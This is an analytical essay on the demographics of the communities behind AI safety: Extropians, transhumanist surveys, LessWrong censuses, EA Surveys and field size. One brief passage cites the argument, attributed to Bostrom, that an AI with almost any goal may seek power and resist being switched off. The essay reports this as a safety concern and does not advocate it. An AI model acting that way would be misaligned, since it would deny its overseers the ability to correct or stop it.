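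Yoshua Bengio thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away until ChatGPT changed his mind. At first he looked for its failures, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. By the summer of 2023 he put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence. In Time's article *Yoshua Bengio*, he said it was psychologically hard to realise that work he had thought good for humanity might be catastrophic.

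Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, announced in May 2023 that he was leaving Google. That month he and Bengio were the lead signatories of a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, according to the AI podcast Obsolete. Hughes says Hinton calls himself a socialist. In 2024 Bengio wrote that "the three most cited experts in the field of AI are now worried". He was giving a reason to take the danger seriously, not answering Gebru and Torres, but his point also serves as a reply to them. Governments had become involved too, and Bengio was by then chairing an international scientific report on AI safety with more than 70 experts and a panel from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations.

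People who hold this view can concede that the 1990s founders mattered and were a demographically narrow group. But they deny that premise 2 explains where today's concern comes from, and they doubt that premise 3 applies to anyone who joined recently.

Bengio's story only partly supports this case. The transhumanists' arguments had been in print for years without persuading him, and he changed his mind only because of a machine. But when he started reading about AI safety in 2023, people in the lineage had already helped to write the literature he found. His 2024 essay relies partly on the idea that an AI with almost any goal may seek power and resist being switched off, which Bostrom had set out in *Superintelligence*. Newcomers like him may inherit the lineage's choice of questions along with its ideas.

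The newcomers fit the profile only in part. Bengio lives in Montreal, and neither he nor Hinton is known as a libertarian, but both are men who spent their careers in computing. Concern about AI risk can spread to many people like them without changing the field's sex ratio or its range of disciplines.

West Coast Stat Views' blog post *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) rejects the idea that the concern has spread far. It describes those who predict disaster as an outgrowth of techno-optimism and says their ideas still find their greatest audience among techno-optimists. This is an opinion, and the post does not measure that audience.

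A count of how today's workers entered the field would be better evidence. The view would fail if most of them came through LessWrong or effective altruism, or if the newcomers were famous signatories while the older network still chose and funded the research. The claim is hardest to check for staff at AI companies, where a colleague of Bengio's who became worried in 2023 can have the same job title as a graduate who read *Superintelligence* in a student group.

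### Defenders who want the imbalance corrected

Some people inside the field think its arguments are sound and its membership too narrow. Claire Short, who proposed a programme called Athena for women in alignment research, described a "predominantly male field" that risked losing qualified women. Her main evidence was interviews with women in alignment and effective altruism. She later regretted emphasising published studies in her proposal, because readers had taken them as proof of its value. Interviews can show why some women think of leaving, but not how many do, or whether they leave more often than men.

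People can support such a programme without accepting premise 5. If a field is short of researchers and working conditions drive some of them out, it gets less done, whether or not those who leave would have asked different questions.

*Bridging EA's Gender Gap* collected suggestions from 60 people, who focused on recruitment and visibility. They proposed outreach to groups with more women, more women as keynote speakers and leaders, and borrowing methods from university science programmes with the same problem. These proposals assume that the movement's own habits cause at least part of the gap, which is hard to reconcile with the view that computing accounts for all of it.

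Brennan and Bengio concede more to the critics. Brennan wants the discussion of humanity's future to include more people who did not grow up obsessed with science fiction. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* lists the concentration of expertise, power and capital in a "small non-representative" group as one of AI's harms. He was describing AI developers, not safety researchers, but many safety researchers work for the same companies.

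## Who the transhumanists of the 1990s and 2000s were

The critics' first premise is that the people who organised concern about dangerous AI in the 1990s mostly fitted the profile and were mostly white. Nobody seems to have published a head count of the Extropians in that decade. The surviving evidence consists of a few press profiles, members' remarks on their own mailing list, a 2002 poll of the list, and later surveys of the wider transhumanist movement. The surveys are firmer evidence than the profiles and remarks, but they describe people who filled in a questionnaire ten or twenty years after the Extropians organised.

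### The surveys Extropians proposed

The Extropians came close to measuring their own makeup several times. In July 1996 Max More reposted the Extropian Principles, his statement of the attitudes that members shared. Hanson (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, asked whether people on the list held those attitudes, or whether something simpler predicted who would call themselves Extropian. He guessed that members mainly had in common "technical understanding" and a willingness to think carefully about the future. He suggested giving the same questions to Extropians and to a control sample of outsiders, then finding which answers best separated the two groups.

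The control sample was the valuable part of this idea, because it would have shown how Extropians differed from other people on email lists, who in 1996 were also mostly technically minded men.

More answered the same day, in *Re: The Extropian Principles*. He doubted that technical understanding would identify likely Extropians, though he thought it often contributed to their sympathies. He said many members were INTP or ENTP, two of the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types, but called this a "fairly crude measure". He wanted to broaden the group's appeal, and worried that looking for simple criteria would lead it to recruit only people who already thought alike. About the survey, he asked Hanson, "Are you offering?!" No results from one have surfaced.

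A thread from late 1997, *SUGGESTION: ExI Member Surveys?*, began with a proposal for polls on the institute's website about members' jobs, incomes and computers. Voting might be limited to paying members, but anyone could read the results. One subscriber objected that the group would be doing market research on itself for spammers.

Chris Rasch proposed the door survey in February 2001 and asked the list whether anyone had run one before. It could have gone ahead at Extro 5, the institute's conference that June, but there is no sign that it did, and no earlier results have turned up.

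### Men and women

The only evidence about the sex ratio in the 1990s comes from the exchange that led to Rasch's proposal. Amara Graps had attended three of the four Extro conferences held by then, in 1994, 1995 and 1997. She remembered that roughly a third of the attendees were women, most of whom had not come as someone's partner. Rasch doubted this, but had attended only the 1997 conference and acknowledged that Graps might be right.

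Even if Rasch was right, women would have made up a larger share of the conference attendees than of the later survey respondents. If 100 people attended, 33 of them women, and 16 of those women came only to accompany someone, women would still be 17 of the remaining 84, or 20%. For their share to fall to 10%, about 26 of the 33 women must have come only for a partner's sake, and all the men out of their own interest. These figures depend on one person's memory of the crowd, though, and Graps may have noticed the women because there were few of them elsewhere in the movement.

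The list itself was more heavily male. Hughes reported that more than 80% of respondents to a poll of the Extropians' list in February and March 2002 were male. Another 8% chose "Other", which covered people who were neither, both or changing, so women made up less than 12%. He did not report how many people had answered. He also wrote that few women took part in the Extropian subculture and that some had left the list, citing its "adolescent, hyper-masculine style of argumentation". That could help explain why Graps saw more women at conferences than the poll found, since women who disliked the arguments online could still enjoy the talks.

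Two later surveys of the broader movement found almost identical sex ratios. The WTA released its third membership survey on 15 January 2008, and Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, called it "predictable" that 90% of respondents were male. This appears to be the 2007 survey of 760 members that Cremer and Kemp cited. Terasem Movement, a transhumanist non-profit founded by Martine Rothblatt, paid for the second survey. Pellissier (2012), who ran it, reported in *Transhumanists* that 818 people answered some or all of its 49 questions between 10 and 18 July 2012. Of those who gave their sex, 90.1% were male and 9.9% female.

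The match does not rule out that both surveys overstated the share of men. Pellissier found his respondents largely through well-connected transhumanists. David Orban told his followers on three social networks, Alex Lightman told his 5,000 Facebook friends and 3,500 subscribers, and IEET carried an announcement. Amara Angelica, the editor of another site, refused to post a link because she was concerned about privacy and the survey's methodology. If women in the movement were less likely to follow these men, or to spend time on a long questionnaire, his survey would have undercounted them, and the WTA's could have too. Still, a movement that was 70% male would produce a 90% male sample only if women answered at about a quarter of men's rate.

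Several women were nevertheless prominent. Natasha Vita-More, an artist then known as Nancie Clark, belonged to the Los Angeles circle around More, whom she later married. In 2001 she announced the Progress Action Coalition, an Extropian political group meant to defend new technologies against their opponents. Romana Machado worked at Apple on the Newton, an early handheld computer, and released Stego, a free program that hid messages inside other data. Hughes names Kathryn Aegis, whom he describes as a feminist, as one of the four people who most influenced the WTA's founding documents, along with Bostrom, David Pearce and the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg.

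The press made these women more visible than their numbers would have. *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan's (1995) Observer profile of the Extropians, named twelve of them, including three women: Clark, Machado and Regina Pancake, who worked for a company that made props for science fiction films. Women were thus a quarter of those named, more than double their share in the 2002 poll. But journalists choose people who will interest readers, and More had asked McClellan not to interview Machado, saying she was more interested in promoting herself than Extropy.

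The best-supported part of the profile is that the transhumanists were mostly male. The 2002, 2007 and 2012 surveys all show a male majority, and nobody on the list in 2001 claimed that women were anywhere near half. The size of that majority in the 1990s is less certain, and Graps's recollection is a reason to be wary of applying the 90% figure to that decade.

### Politics

Hughes presented the first version of *The Politics of Transhumanism* at an academic conference in November 2001. He argued that transhumanists had generally held a militant form of the libertarianism common in American internet culture, but that this was changing. He described four strands: the Extropians' libertarianism, the WTA's liberal democratic politics, a neo-Nazi fringe, and a left-wing transhumanism that still consisted of only scattered writers and projects.

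In the Extropians' case, he had plenty of evidence. The first issue of their magazine, in 1988, listed libertarian politics among its subjects. In 1991 the magazine published an essay on how private companies could produce law and one by More on "Order Without Orderers". "Spontaneous order", the belief that free exchange organises society better than a state can, became one of the Extropian Principles. More softened it to "Open Society" in 2000 and argued that Extropian ideas were compatible with several kinds of liberal society. He was moving away from many of his readers, since 56% of respondents to the 2002 poll still called themselves libertarian or chose "anarchist/self-governance".

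Another 15% of respondents chose "Other", and Hughes took most of these to favour a minimal state, which would make about 70% of the list broadly libertarian. But he was not a neutral observer. After his talk he became deeply involved in reorganising the WTA, and some Extropians thought he wanted to use it to promote left-wing politics. The 56% figure does not depend on his interpretation, and it is high enough to support his point about the Extropians.

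The WTA was different. *Politics of the WTA* (Hughes 2006), a message to an Extropian mailing list, reports how members answered the question "How would you describe your politics?" in 2003 and 2005. Hughes was replying to people who called the WTA a socialist organisation, so he had a motive to play down the left. He offered members 21 answers, from "Randian/Objectivist" to "Communist", and later sorted most of them into four groups. The table combines his "Socialists" and "Progressives" as the left, alongside the results of the 2002 and 2012 surveys.

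| Survey | Libertarian | Left | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians' list, 2002 | 56% | 18% | 27% |
| WTA members, 2003 | 23% | 35% | 43% |
| WTA members, 2005 | 22% | 38% | 39% |
| Terasem respondents, 2012 | 27% | 54% | 16% |

Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding, and the published Terasem shares add up to 97%. The WTA's large last column includes moderates, conservatives, people with no politics (15% and then 12%), and "upwingers", a label the futurist FM-2030 coined for a politics beyond left and right.

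Libertarians were more than twice as common on the Extropians' list as in the WTA. If anything, the gap is wider than the table shows, because Hughes counted "European Liberal", a free-market label but often a milder one, as libertarian. Without it, the libertarian share of the WTA falls to 17% in 2003 and 15% in 2005. Counting the 7% who called themselves libertarian socialists as libertarians would raise the original WTA figures to 30% and 29%, still only about half the Extropian figure.

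Hughes has more recently recalled that about 20% of WTA members were libertarians and about twice as many were on the left. These numbers support his estimate for libertarians. The left outnumbered them by 1.5 to one in 2003 and 1.7 to one in 2005, so "twice" is slightly too high for those years.

Terasem's figures are harder to interpret because the largest group, 32.7%, chose "Liberal", which usually means the moderate left in the United States but can mean support for free markets in much of Europe. Some of the 54% in the table's left-wing column may belong in the column beside it. Pellissier saw a lasting split between supporters and opponents of government. He wrote that his respondents were alike in nearly everything except politics, where no view had an overwhelming majority.

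The libertarian part of the profile is thus well supported for the Extropians but wrong for the WTA, at least in its first decade. Grouping both as "transhumanists" therefore gives a misleading picture of their politics.

### How far back the surveys reach

The surveys are a poor guide to who the founders were, mainly because the respondents were so young. In the 2002 poll, 58% were between 16 and 30, so they had been between 7 and 21 in 1993. Most respondents were too young to have been founders in the early 1990s, and many must have joined the list years later.

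Publicity also changed the group. Hughes credits an article by the journalist Ed Regis in Wired, "Meet the Extropians", with making them far better known after October 1994. A few months later, McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people reading the list. According to Hughes, a growing number of non-libertarians began to speak up on the list in the late 1990s, and by 2002 thousands of people had subscribed at some point. If he is right, the share of libertarians among Extropians was probably higher in 1993 than the 56% of 2002, though nobody polled them in 1993.

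The WTA members of 2003 are an even poorer stand-in. The two organisations overlapped, since the Extropy Institute became a WTA affiliate and More and Vita-More were honorary vice-chairs of the WTA by 2006. But the WTA had 1,500 "basic members" in early 2002, so even if all 360 people who were paying the Extropy Institute in 1995 had joined, they would have made up less than a quarter of the total. The WTA's founders also wrote documents for it that were less libertarian than the Extropians', which probably attracted people whom the Extropians had put off.

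Likewise, the 2002 poll of the Extropians' list cannot show that transhumanists in general were libertarians. No survey can describe the few people who went from the list into AI safety, and their own writings are better evidence about them.

### Jobs and money

The Extropians McClellan met came from varied backgrounds. Max More had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford before starting a doctorate in Los Angeles, Clark painted, Pancake made film props, and of the three women only Machado worked in computing. McClellan's summary of the group begins with programmers but gives no proportions, and he might have mentioned them even if they made up only a third of the group.

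There are no figures for Extropians' occupations, so the best available evidence is the Terasem survey. Of its respondents, 27.8% worked in computing or mathematics, 13.0% in arts, design, entertainment or sports, 10.5% in the life, physical or social sciences, and 9.1% in education. Computing or mathematics was the largest category, far above its share of jobs in any country.

Pellissier (2012), in *My Favorite H+ Philosophers*, complained that 37.9% of respondents worked in mathematics, science or computers, and asked, "Where's everyone else?" He wanted transhumanists to appeal to more sociable and artistic people, though about six in ten respondents did not report a job in those fields. Hanson's "technical understanding" describes transhumanists better than "employed in software", because a philosopher or an artist can have it too. The evidence partly supports the software trait. People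 in computing were heavily over-represented, but there is no evidence that they were a majority, and for the 1990s there are only descriptions.

Hughes also called the culture behind transhumanism "affluent", a trait that is not part of the usual profile. Judged by income, the word suits about a quarter of the respondents to his 2002 poll, the 24% who earned $100,000 or more a year. Another 30% earned between $10,000 and $50,000, and 30% earned less than $10,000. Hughes presumed that many of the poorest were students, which fits their ages and the fact that most respondents had done some postgraduate study. These students may well have come from comfortable families and gone on to earn good salaries.

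### California and the English language

The Extropians were based in California, where Los Angeles was at least as important to them as the Bay Area. More ran the institute from an upstairs room in his Los Angeles apartment. The Bay Area hosted the first Extro conference and had a household in Sunnyvale called the Exclave, where Machado lived with two Extropian partners, Dave Krieger and Geoff Dale. Hughes reported in 2002 that small groups also met in Washington and Boston, and that most people who considered themselves Extropians had never met another one.

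In late 2001 E. Shaun Russell, the institute's operations officer, posted a breakdown of where its members lived to the list, to help people who wanted to form local groups. He put 24.8% of members in "Other (USA)", a category for US members outside the places he counted separately, and concluded that members were "quite spread out". He warned that the figures missed many people who were Extropian in outlook but had not joined, including "a lot" in Sweden and Australia, and that they understated the numbers in Germany and Canada. The higher dues for overseas members would have contributed to the undercount.

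Russell's figures date from after the 1990s, but a group with a quarter of its members scattered around the United States was not strictly a Bay Area circle. Of the five traits, the Bay Area one has the weakest support for this period, and it may come partly from hindsight, since AI safety organisations later settled there. McClellan's description of most members as "American" has better support.

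No survey seems to have asked what language members spoke at home. Everyone on the Extropians' list had to write in English, so their use of it doesn't show where they came from. Max More was English. Bostrom and Sandberg were Swedes, and Sandberg had founded a Swedish transhumanist group, Aleph. By early 2002 the WTA had affiliated groups in the United States, Europe, South America and Asia. Pellissier asked his respondents whether they lived in a city, a town or a village, but did not report their countries. Most members very likely spoke English at home, since the movement did its business in English on the early internet.

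### Race

Critics' description of transhumanists as white has more support than some other parts of their profile, but the evidence comes late. Hughes used the word "white" in 2001 without giving a figure, and he reported no figures on race from the 2002 poll. In the Terasem survey, 85.4% of respondents were white, 3.3% Asian, 1.0% black and 10.0% of multiple races. Some respondents objected to the question. One called it "stupid", and another gave their race as "Human (for now)". Such respondents may have skipped the question or chosen "multiple races" in protest, so the 10% could be too high.

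Without the respondents' countries, we can't tell how far 85.4% white is from the baseline. A group drawn entirely from Sweden could be 85% white without unusual recruitment, but the same figure would be hard to explain in a group from Californian technology companies. IEET, reporting on a later survey of left-wing transhumanists, wrote that they too had work to do to reach beyond "the male white/European base". So the description probably fits the 1990s as well, but nobody measured it then.

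Bostrom's 1996 email concerns members' views on race rather than their own race, as does an episode that Hughes helped to start. In 2000 he revealed that a site in a transhumanist webring, a chain of linked websites, contained neo-Nazi propaganda and called for a racial eugenics programme. The webring's members argued over whether to expel the site. Some defended its right to be there on free-speech grounds, though most abhorred its views. The webring's owner closed the whole ring rather than remove the site, and another member set up a replacement that barred racist sites. In February 2002 the WTA voted that doctrines of racial supremacy were incompatible with transhumanism and that groups promoting them could not affiliate. When Hughes polled WTA members in 2003, 1% described their politics as far right, and by 2005 the figure rounded to zero.

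## How far the profile persisted on LessWrong and in effective altruism

Most of AI safety's early recruits came through LessWrong or effective altruism. Both communities have surveyed themselves repeatedly, LessWrong since 2009 and effective altruism since 2014, and these surveys are the best available evidence of whether the transhumanists' profile lasted. Much of it lasted on LessWrong, where about nine in ten respondents are male by birth, more than half work or study in computing, and about a quarter are libertarians. Effective altruists are also mostly men, but by a smaller margin, and few are libertarians.

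### The LessWrong censuses

LessWrong was months old when the blogger Scott Alexander ran its first survey. *Survey Results* (2009) reported that 160 of the 166 respondents were male and five were female. It gave no figures for occupation or country, though one reader commented that most members seemed to be in computers or engineering. Volunteers have repeated the survey, which they call a census, in most years since. The table shows the main traits in five editions.

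| Census | Responses | Male | Computing | United States | Libertarian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 96.4% | not reported | not reported | 45% | 93.6% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 89% | 37.5% | not reported | 32.3% | 86% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 89.2% | 38.4% | 54.9% | 30.3% | 84.6% |
| 2023 | 558 | 89.3% | 56.5% | 49.6% | 25.2% | 78.9% |
| 2024 | 279 | 91.6% | 57.7% | 49.3% | 27.5% | 77.9% |

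The computing column combines respondents who worked or studied in programming and IT, academic computer science or AI. The last column leaves out Hispanic respondents, whom the organisers counted separately.

In 2012 LessWrong closely resembled the transhumanist movement demographically. The shares of male, white and libertarian respondents in Terasem's July survey of transhumanists were within about three percentage points of those in LessWrong's census, though many people may have answered both. The main difference was in occupation, with computing and mathematics accounting for 27.8% of Terasem's respondents and 47.6% of LessWrong's.

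### Sex and gender on LessWrong

In *2011 Survey Results* Alexander called the forum "abysmally male-dominated" but noted that women's share had tripled in two years, from 3% to 8.4%. The 3% figure came from five women among 166 respondents. Even if that sample was random, the forum could have been anywhere from 1% to 7% female, so the true rise may have been small. Women were 10.1% of respondents in *2012 Survey Results* and 11.9% in *2014 Survey Results*. Their share was 10.7% in 2023, and by 2024 it was back to 8.4%.

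LessWrong remained about 90% male even as much of its membership changed. In the 2023 census, the median respondent had been in the community for five years, and 65% had never taken the census before. The average age rose only from 27.8 in 2012 to 32 in 2024, which suggests that younger people kept joining.

These figures describe sex, which the recent censuses specify as sex assigned at birth, and by that measure LessWrong is as male as it ever was. The organisers also ask about gender, and the share of men by that measure has fallen. It was 86% in 2012, counting trans men, about 76% in 2023 and 81% in 2024. Some of the decline comes from trans women, who were 13% of the women in 2012 and 44% (14 of 32) in 2024. More respondents also now describe themselves as non-binary.

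Volunteer surveys attract the keenest members, who might be more male than the rest. One reader of the 2011 results tested this on 822 of the respondents, combining their karma (the points other users give to posts and comments), how much of Yudkowsky's writing they had read and how long they had been around into a single measure of attachment to the community. Men and women scored about the same. This suggests that the share of men was similar among the casual and keen readers who answered, but the test leaves out people who never saw the survey or ignored it. Several of Alexander's friends in the community were in that group, including one who spent her time in the forum's chat channel and another who mostly went to meetups.

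### Computing, location and language

Computing has become more dominant on LessWrong, with its share of census respondents rising by 19 points between 2012 and 2024. AI accounted for 12 of those points, growing from 3.3% to 15.4% of respondents. Most of the rest came from practical computing, while academic computer science barely changed. The AI category includes everyone who builds or studies AI, so it doesn't measure how many respondents work on AI safety. Screwtape, the pseudonymous volunteer who has run the recent censuses, noted that the line between AI and ordinary programming had blurred, which could move people between the two categories without changing computing's total.

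Most LessWrong readers lack the profile's link to the Bay Area. About half of respondents gave the United States as their country, down slightly from 2012. Finland, Australia and Canada had more respondents per head of population than the United States in 2012, although Finland had only 15. The regular demographic questions do not separate California from the rest of the United States, but the 2023 census asked whether people had ever been to the in-person LessWrong community in the Bay Area. Of the 475 who answered, 82.5% never had, and 5.7% had spent a few years in it. The Bay Area probably matters more to AI safety than these numbers suggest, because it has offices, group houses and a dense social life that readers elsewhere lack.

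The censuses also provide figures on language, unlike the surveys of the early transhumanists. English was the first language of 67.3% of respondents in 2012 and the primary language of 70.7% in 2023. German was second in both years, at 4.5% and then 9.2%. All respondents could read English, but nearly a third had a different first or primary language. It is therefore accurate to call LessWrong English-speaking, but it would be an overstatement to say its members came from the English-speaking world.

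### Politics on LessWrong

Libertarian was the most popular label in 2009, when 62 of the 138 people with readable answers (45%) chose it. Another 28 people left the question blank or, in some cases, sent Alexander manifestos that he could not classify. Including them lowers the libertarian share to 37%. Alexander calculated the 32.3% for 2011 from everyone who took part, including those who gave no political view. Among people who picked a label, it was 33.4%. The libertarian share therefore fell by about 12 points in two years among people with a classifiable answer, and by about five points among everyone who took part.

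By 2011 liberals, at 34.5%, had overtaken libertarians on LessWrong, and socialists were at 26.6%. A reader who measured attachment to the community found that long-standing members were more likely to be libertarian, but that heavy readers and frequent posters were no more libertarian than others who had been members as long. The reader thought older members were more libertarian because LessWrong had grown out of Overcoming Bias, a relatively libertarian blog, and had since attracted more people from outside the United States, who were more likely to be socialists.

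Newcomers seem to have reduced the libertarian share of LessWrong for a few years, after which it levelled off. It was 25.2% in both 2014 and 2023, and 27.5% in 2024, a rise well within what chance would produce in samples of this size. These figures are close to the 22% of WTA members who were libertarians in 2005, and far below the 56% on the Extropians' list in 2002. If the forum inherited its politics from the transhumanists, it inherited them from the wider movement rather than from the Extropians.

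The Extropian figure included anarchists. On LessWrong, libertarians and anarchists together made up just under 30% in both 2023 and 2024, though that may be too high for the comparison because some anarchists are on the left. Libertarians remain a much larger minority on LessWrong than in effective altruism, but liberals and social democrats together outnumbered them two to one in 2024.

### Comparing one LessWrong census with another

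Changes in the questions make the political figures hard to compare across censuses. The first censuses offered five labels: libertarian, conservative, liberal, socialist and communist. In 2014 "socialist" became "social democrat", which is easier for a moderate to choose. By 2022 the list was longer, and a mistake in the form also let people write in their own answers. Screwtape suspected that the write-ins had taken votes from the standard labels, and in 2023 moved them to a separate question. Liberal was then the most common answer. An increase in liberals between those two censuses would be very weak evidence that respondents' politics had changed.

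Alexander asked about politics three times in the 2012 census, so the results show how much the wording of the question affected the answers. Replacing "liberal" and "socialist" with "progressive" made little difference to the libertarian share, which was 31% of those who answered the standard question and 30% of those who answered the later one. The published figures, 30.3% and 23.5%, differ by more than most of the changes between censuses, but Alexander's percentages included people who skipped the question. About a fifth of respondents seem to have skipped the later one, as they did others near it. The third question allowed a much wider choice of labels, and only 91 people called themselves libertarian, compared with 359 on the standard question. Another 102 chose "left-libertarian", and others called themselves pragmatists or futarchists. Futarchy is Robin Hanson's proposal to choose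 policies by betting on their results.

Turnout is a more serious problem. The census had 3,083 respondents in 2016, about 300 in 2017, 61 in 2020, 186 in 2022, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. These numbers depended heavily on how people heard about the survey. The 2016 edition, called the LessWrong Diaspora Survey, probably reached people who had left the forum for their own blogs. By contrast, *2022 Survey Results* records that 172 of the 186 responses arrived in the first week, so that survey mostly reached people who happened to be looking at LessWrong that week.

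Screwtape put less effort into publicizing the 2024 census, during a busy December, and most of the drop in responses was among newcomers. In 2023, 166 respondents said they had taken an earlier census and 349 said they had not. In 2024 the numbers were 140 and 119. People who first took part in 2023 would count as veterans by 2024, which accounts for a little of this shift, but the later sample is still weighted much more toward established users. That alone could explain its higher male and libertarian shares.

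The sample is also small enough for a few people to change the result. Only 23 respondents in 2024 were female at birth, and if ten more women had responded, the male share would have been 88.4%, the lowest in the table. The apparent rise in men since 2023 and the apparent rise in libertarians are weak evidence that LessWrong is returning to its origins. There is much better evidence that it has stayed overwhelmingly male, because all these censuses found this despite different organisers and very different turnouts.

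For a bigger sample, Screwtape has sometimes used the survey of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's current blog. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* treats the blog's readers as a reasonable approximation of the rationalist community. The survey had 5,982 responses in 2024, partly because every subscriber gets it by email. But a third of LessWrong's own survey respondents in 2023 said they did not belong to the blog's community, and many of the blog's readers may never have visited LessWrong. The blog's survey is therefore larger than LessWrong's but samples a slightly different group.

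The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* opened in December 2025 and was due to close on about 8 January 2026, with an analysis to follow later that month, according to its announcement. LessWrong's *Surveys* index listed the census but still had no results post in June 2026, so the 2024 figures remain the latest.

### The EA Survey

Effective altruism's equivalent is the EA Survey, which began in 2014. Its respondents are also volunteers, but its samples are larger and its organisers publish a margin of error for each figure. The table gives the shares of men and women in every wave with results on gender. The remaining respondents were non-binary or described themselves in some other way.

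| Year | Men | 95% interval for men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 75.9% | 73.1–78.8% | 22.5% |
| 2015 | 73.8% | 71.8–75.8% | 24.2% |
| 2017 | 71.8% | 69.2–74.5% | 26.1% |
| 2018 | 67.9% | 66.1–69.7% | 29.8% |
| 2019 | 70.2% | 68.2–72.2% | 27.5% |
| 2020 | 70.5% | 68.3–72.8% | 26.5% |
| 2022 | 66.2% | 64.6–67.9% | 29.3% |
| 2024 | 68.8% | 66.7–70.9% | 26.3% |

If the respondents were a random sample of effective altruists, 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true share of men. The intervals for 2014 and 2024 are just over two percentage points apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall in men's share between those years. The whole fall had happened by 2018, when the share was slightly lower than in 2024. The intervals for 2018 and 2024 mostly overlap, and the shares in between show no clear trend. The latest rise, from 66.2% to 68.8%, is about the largest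 that chance alone would plausibly produce.

The intervals do not account for people choosing whether to answer. The organisers warn that the movement's true makeup is unknown, and they suspect that less engaged people are under-represented. They received 2,078 responses in 2024, around 40% fewer than in 2022, so a change in the results between those years could reflect who stopped answering.

### Women who joined recently

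Women are a larger share of the people who joined effective altruism recently than of those who joined in its early years. The organisers suggest that women may leave sooner than men, or that the movement may have become less successful at recruiting men or better at recruiting women. The Centre for Effective Altruism had made some effort towards the last of these, publishing its position on diversity and inclusion in 2018 and making its community health team one of its main projects.

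If women leave faster than men, newer members can include a larger share of women than older ones without any change in recruitment. Suppose that 70 men and 30 women join every year, and that after ten years 60% of the men but only 40% of the women are still involved. The group that joined ten years ago now has 42 men and 12 women, so it is 22% women, compared with 30% for the newest group. Anyone comparing the two groups in a single survey would think that recruitment had improved.

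The overall trend gives some support to this explanation. If the movement had been recruiting more women and keeping them as long as men, their share of the whole should have risen as new members replaced old ones, but it fell from 29.8% in 2018 to 26.3% in 2024. Recent joiners are also less likely to be white, and the white share of the whole did fall, from 88.5% in 2017 to 75% in 2024. Still, the groups of recent joiners may be too small to shift the total, or women who stay may be less inclined than men to fill in the survey every year. Following people who joined in the same year through several surveys would be a better test. The organisers said they would examine attrition in a later post.

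### Politics in effective altruism

In 2024, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right. Another 7.3% chose libertarian, a separate answer on the survey. The libertarian share was higher in the survey's early years, then fell and has stayed fairly constant for several waves.

The left has changed more than the libertarians have. Between 2022 and 2024 the share calling themselves "left" fell by more than a quarter, and the centre left grew. One reader suspected that left-wing members had quit after the movement's scandals. The organisers checked by matching people who had identified themselves in both years. They could not find 77% of the 2022 left in the 2024 data, compared with 72% to 74% of the centre left, the centre and the libertarians, so the left had not been unusually likely to drop out of the data. Of the 228 left-wing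 respondents they matched, 61 had moved to the centre left.

Of the 574 matched people who had been on the left, centre left or centre in 2022, only seven chose libertarian two years later. Effective altruism has moved towards the centre, but not back to the libertarian politics of the Extropians.

### Where effective altruists live

The San Francisco Bay Area's share of EA Survey respondents has been falling, while London's has held steady. People may have left California, or membership may have grown faster elsewhere. Either way, the movement now depends less on the Bay Area, even as much of the AI industry has been growing there.

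The organisers left the 2024 nationality results for a separate post but published the universities respondents had attended. Oxford was the most common, followed by Cambridge and Harvard. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. The movement's student groups have recruited heavily at such universities, and Oxford and Cambridge's position at the top suggests that much of its early history took place in England. The movement is better described as centred on a few expensive cities and elite universities in the English-speaking world than as Californian.

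The 2024 EA Survey is the latest in the published demographic series. A shorter survey that might include more detailed political questions was planned for 2025, and the next full one was due in 2026.

### Comparing the two communities

LessWrong's 91.6% is the share of respondents who were male at birth, while the EA Survey's 68.8% is the share who identify as men, so comparing them directly exaggerates the difference. In 2024, 81% of LessWrong respondents identified as men. Men outnumbered women by about seven to one on LessWrong and 2.6 to one in effective altruism. The gap in the share of men is about 12 points, rather than the 23 a direct comparison gives. It shows no sign of closing, since the gap between LessWrong's 2012 census and the first EA Survey in 2014 was about 10 points.

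The political gap is harder to measure because the two surveys offered different answer options. LessWrong asked people to choose among labels such as liberal, libertarian and social democrat. The EA Survey used a left-to-right scale with libertarian as a separate option, so a moderate libertarian might have chosen "centre". But even if everyone who chose the centre or right were libertarian, libertarians would total 23.7% in the EA Survey, still below LessWrong's 27.5%, so the different options cannot plausibly account for the whole gap. Both communities have very few conservatives, with 5% on LessWrong and 4.5% on the right in the EA Survey.

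There is no equally good comparison for computing. The EA Survey's published career figures describe how people hope to do good. In 2024, 18.5% named research as their main strategy and 15% named earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate. A programmer could be in either group. Men were more likely than women to choose each of these strategies, while women were more likely to choose community building, communication or running organisations. The movement's researchers are therefore probably more male than its members as a whole, which matters for AI safety because the field hires researchers.

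LessWrong and effective altruism have similar racial makeups. LessWrong's respondents in 2024 were 77.9% non-Hispanic white, or 81.6% with Hispanic white people included, and effective altruism's were 75% white. The white share of both communities has fallen a long way since their earliest surveys.

The two groups also overlap. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 28% of respondents considered themselves effective altruists and another 35% said "sorta". The difference between the communities must therefore come largely from people who belong to only one of them. Effective altruism has attracted many women and left-leaning people whom LessWrong has not.

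The sex ratio and politics of a field that drew on both communities could vary widely depending on how many recruits came from each. If all its recruits were typical LessWrong respondents, 81% would be men and 27.5% libertarians. If all were typical effective altruists, the figures would be 69% and 7%, and an even split would give about 75% and 17%. These are rough figures, since people who take up AI safety may differ from the other members of either community.

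## Who works in AI safety, and whether growth changed it

The number of people working full-time on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 by September 2025. Technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, while people working on policy, governance and advocacy increased from 100 to 500. Even if everyone from 2022 stayed, nearly two-thirds of the field in 2025 were newcomers. The field's makeup therefore depends more on who joined in those years than on who had come through LessWrong and effective altruism before them.

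### How large the field is

Both totals are rough. The compiler of the 2025 figure used an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on safety. This produced lists of 70 technical organisations and research groups and 45 non-technical ones. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) also puts the 2022 total at about 400, up from an earlier estimate of 300 by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because anyone counting at the time would have started from much the same organisations.

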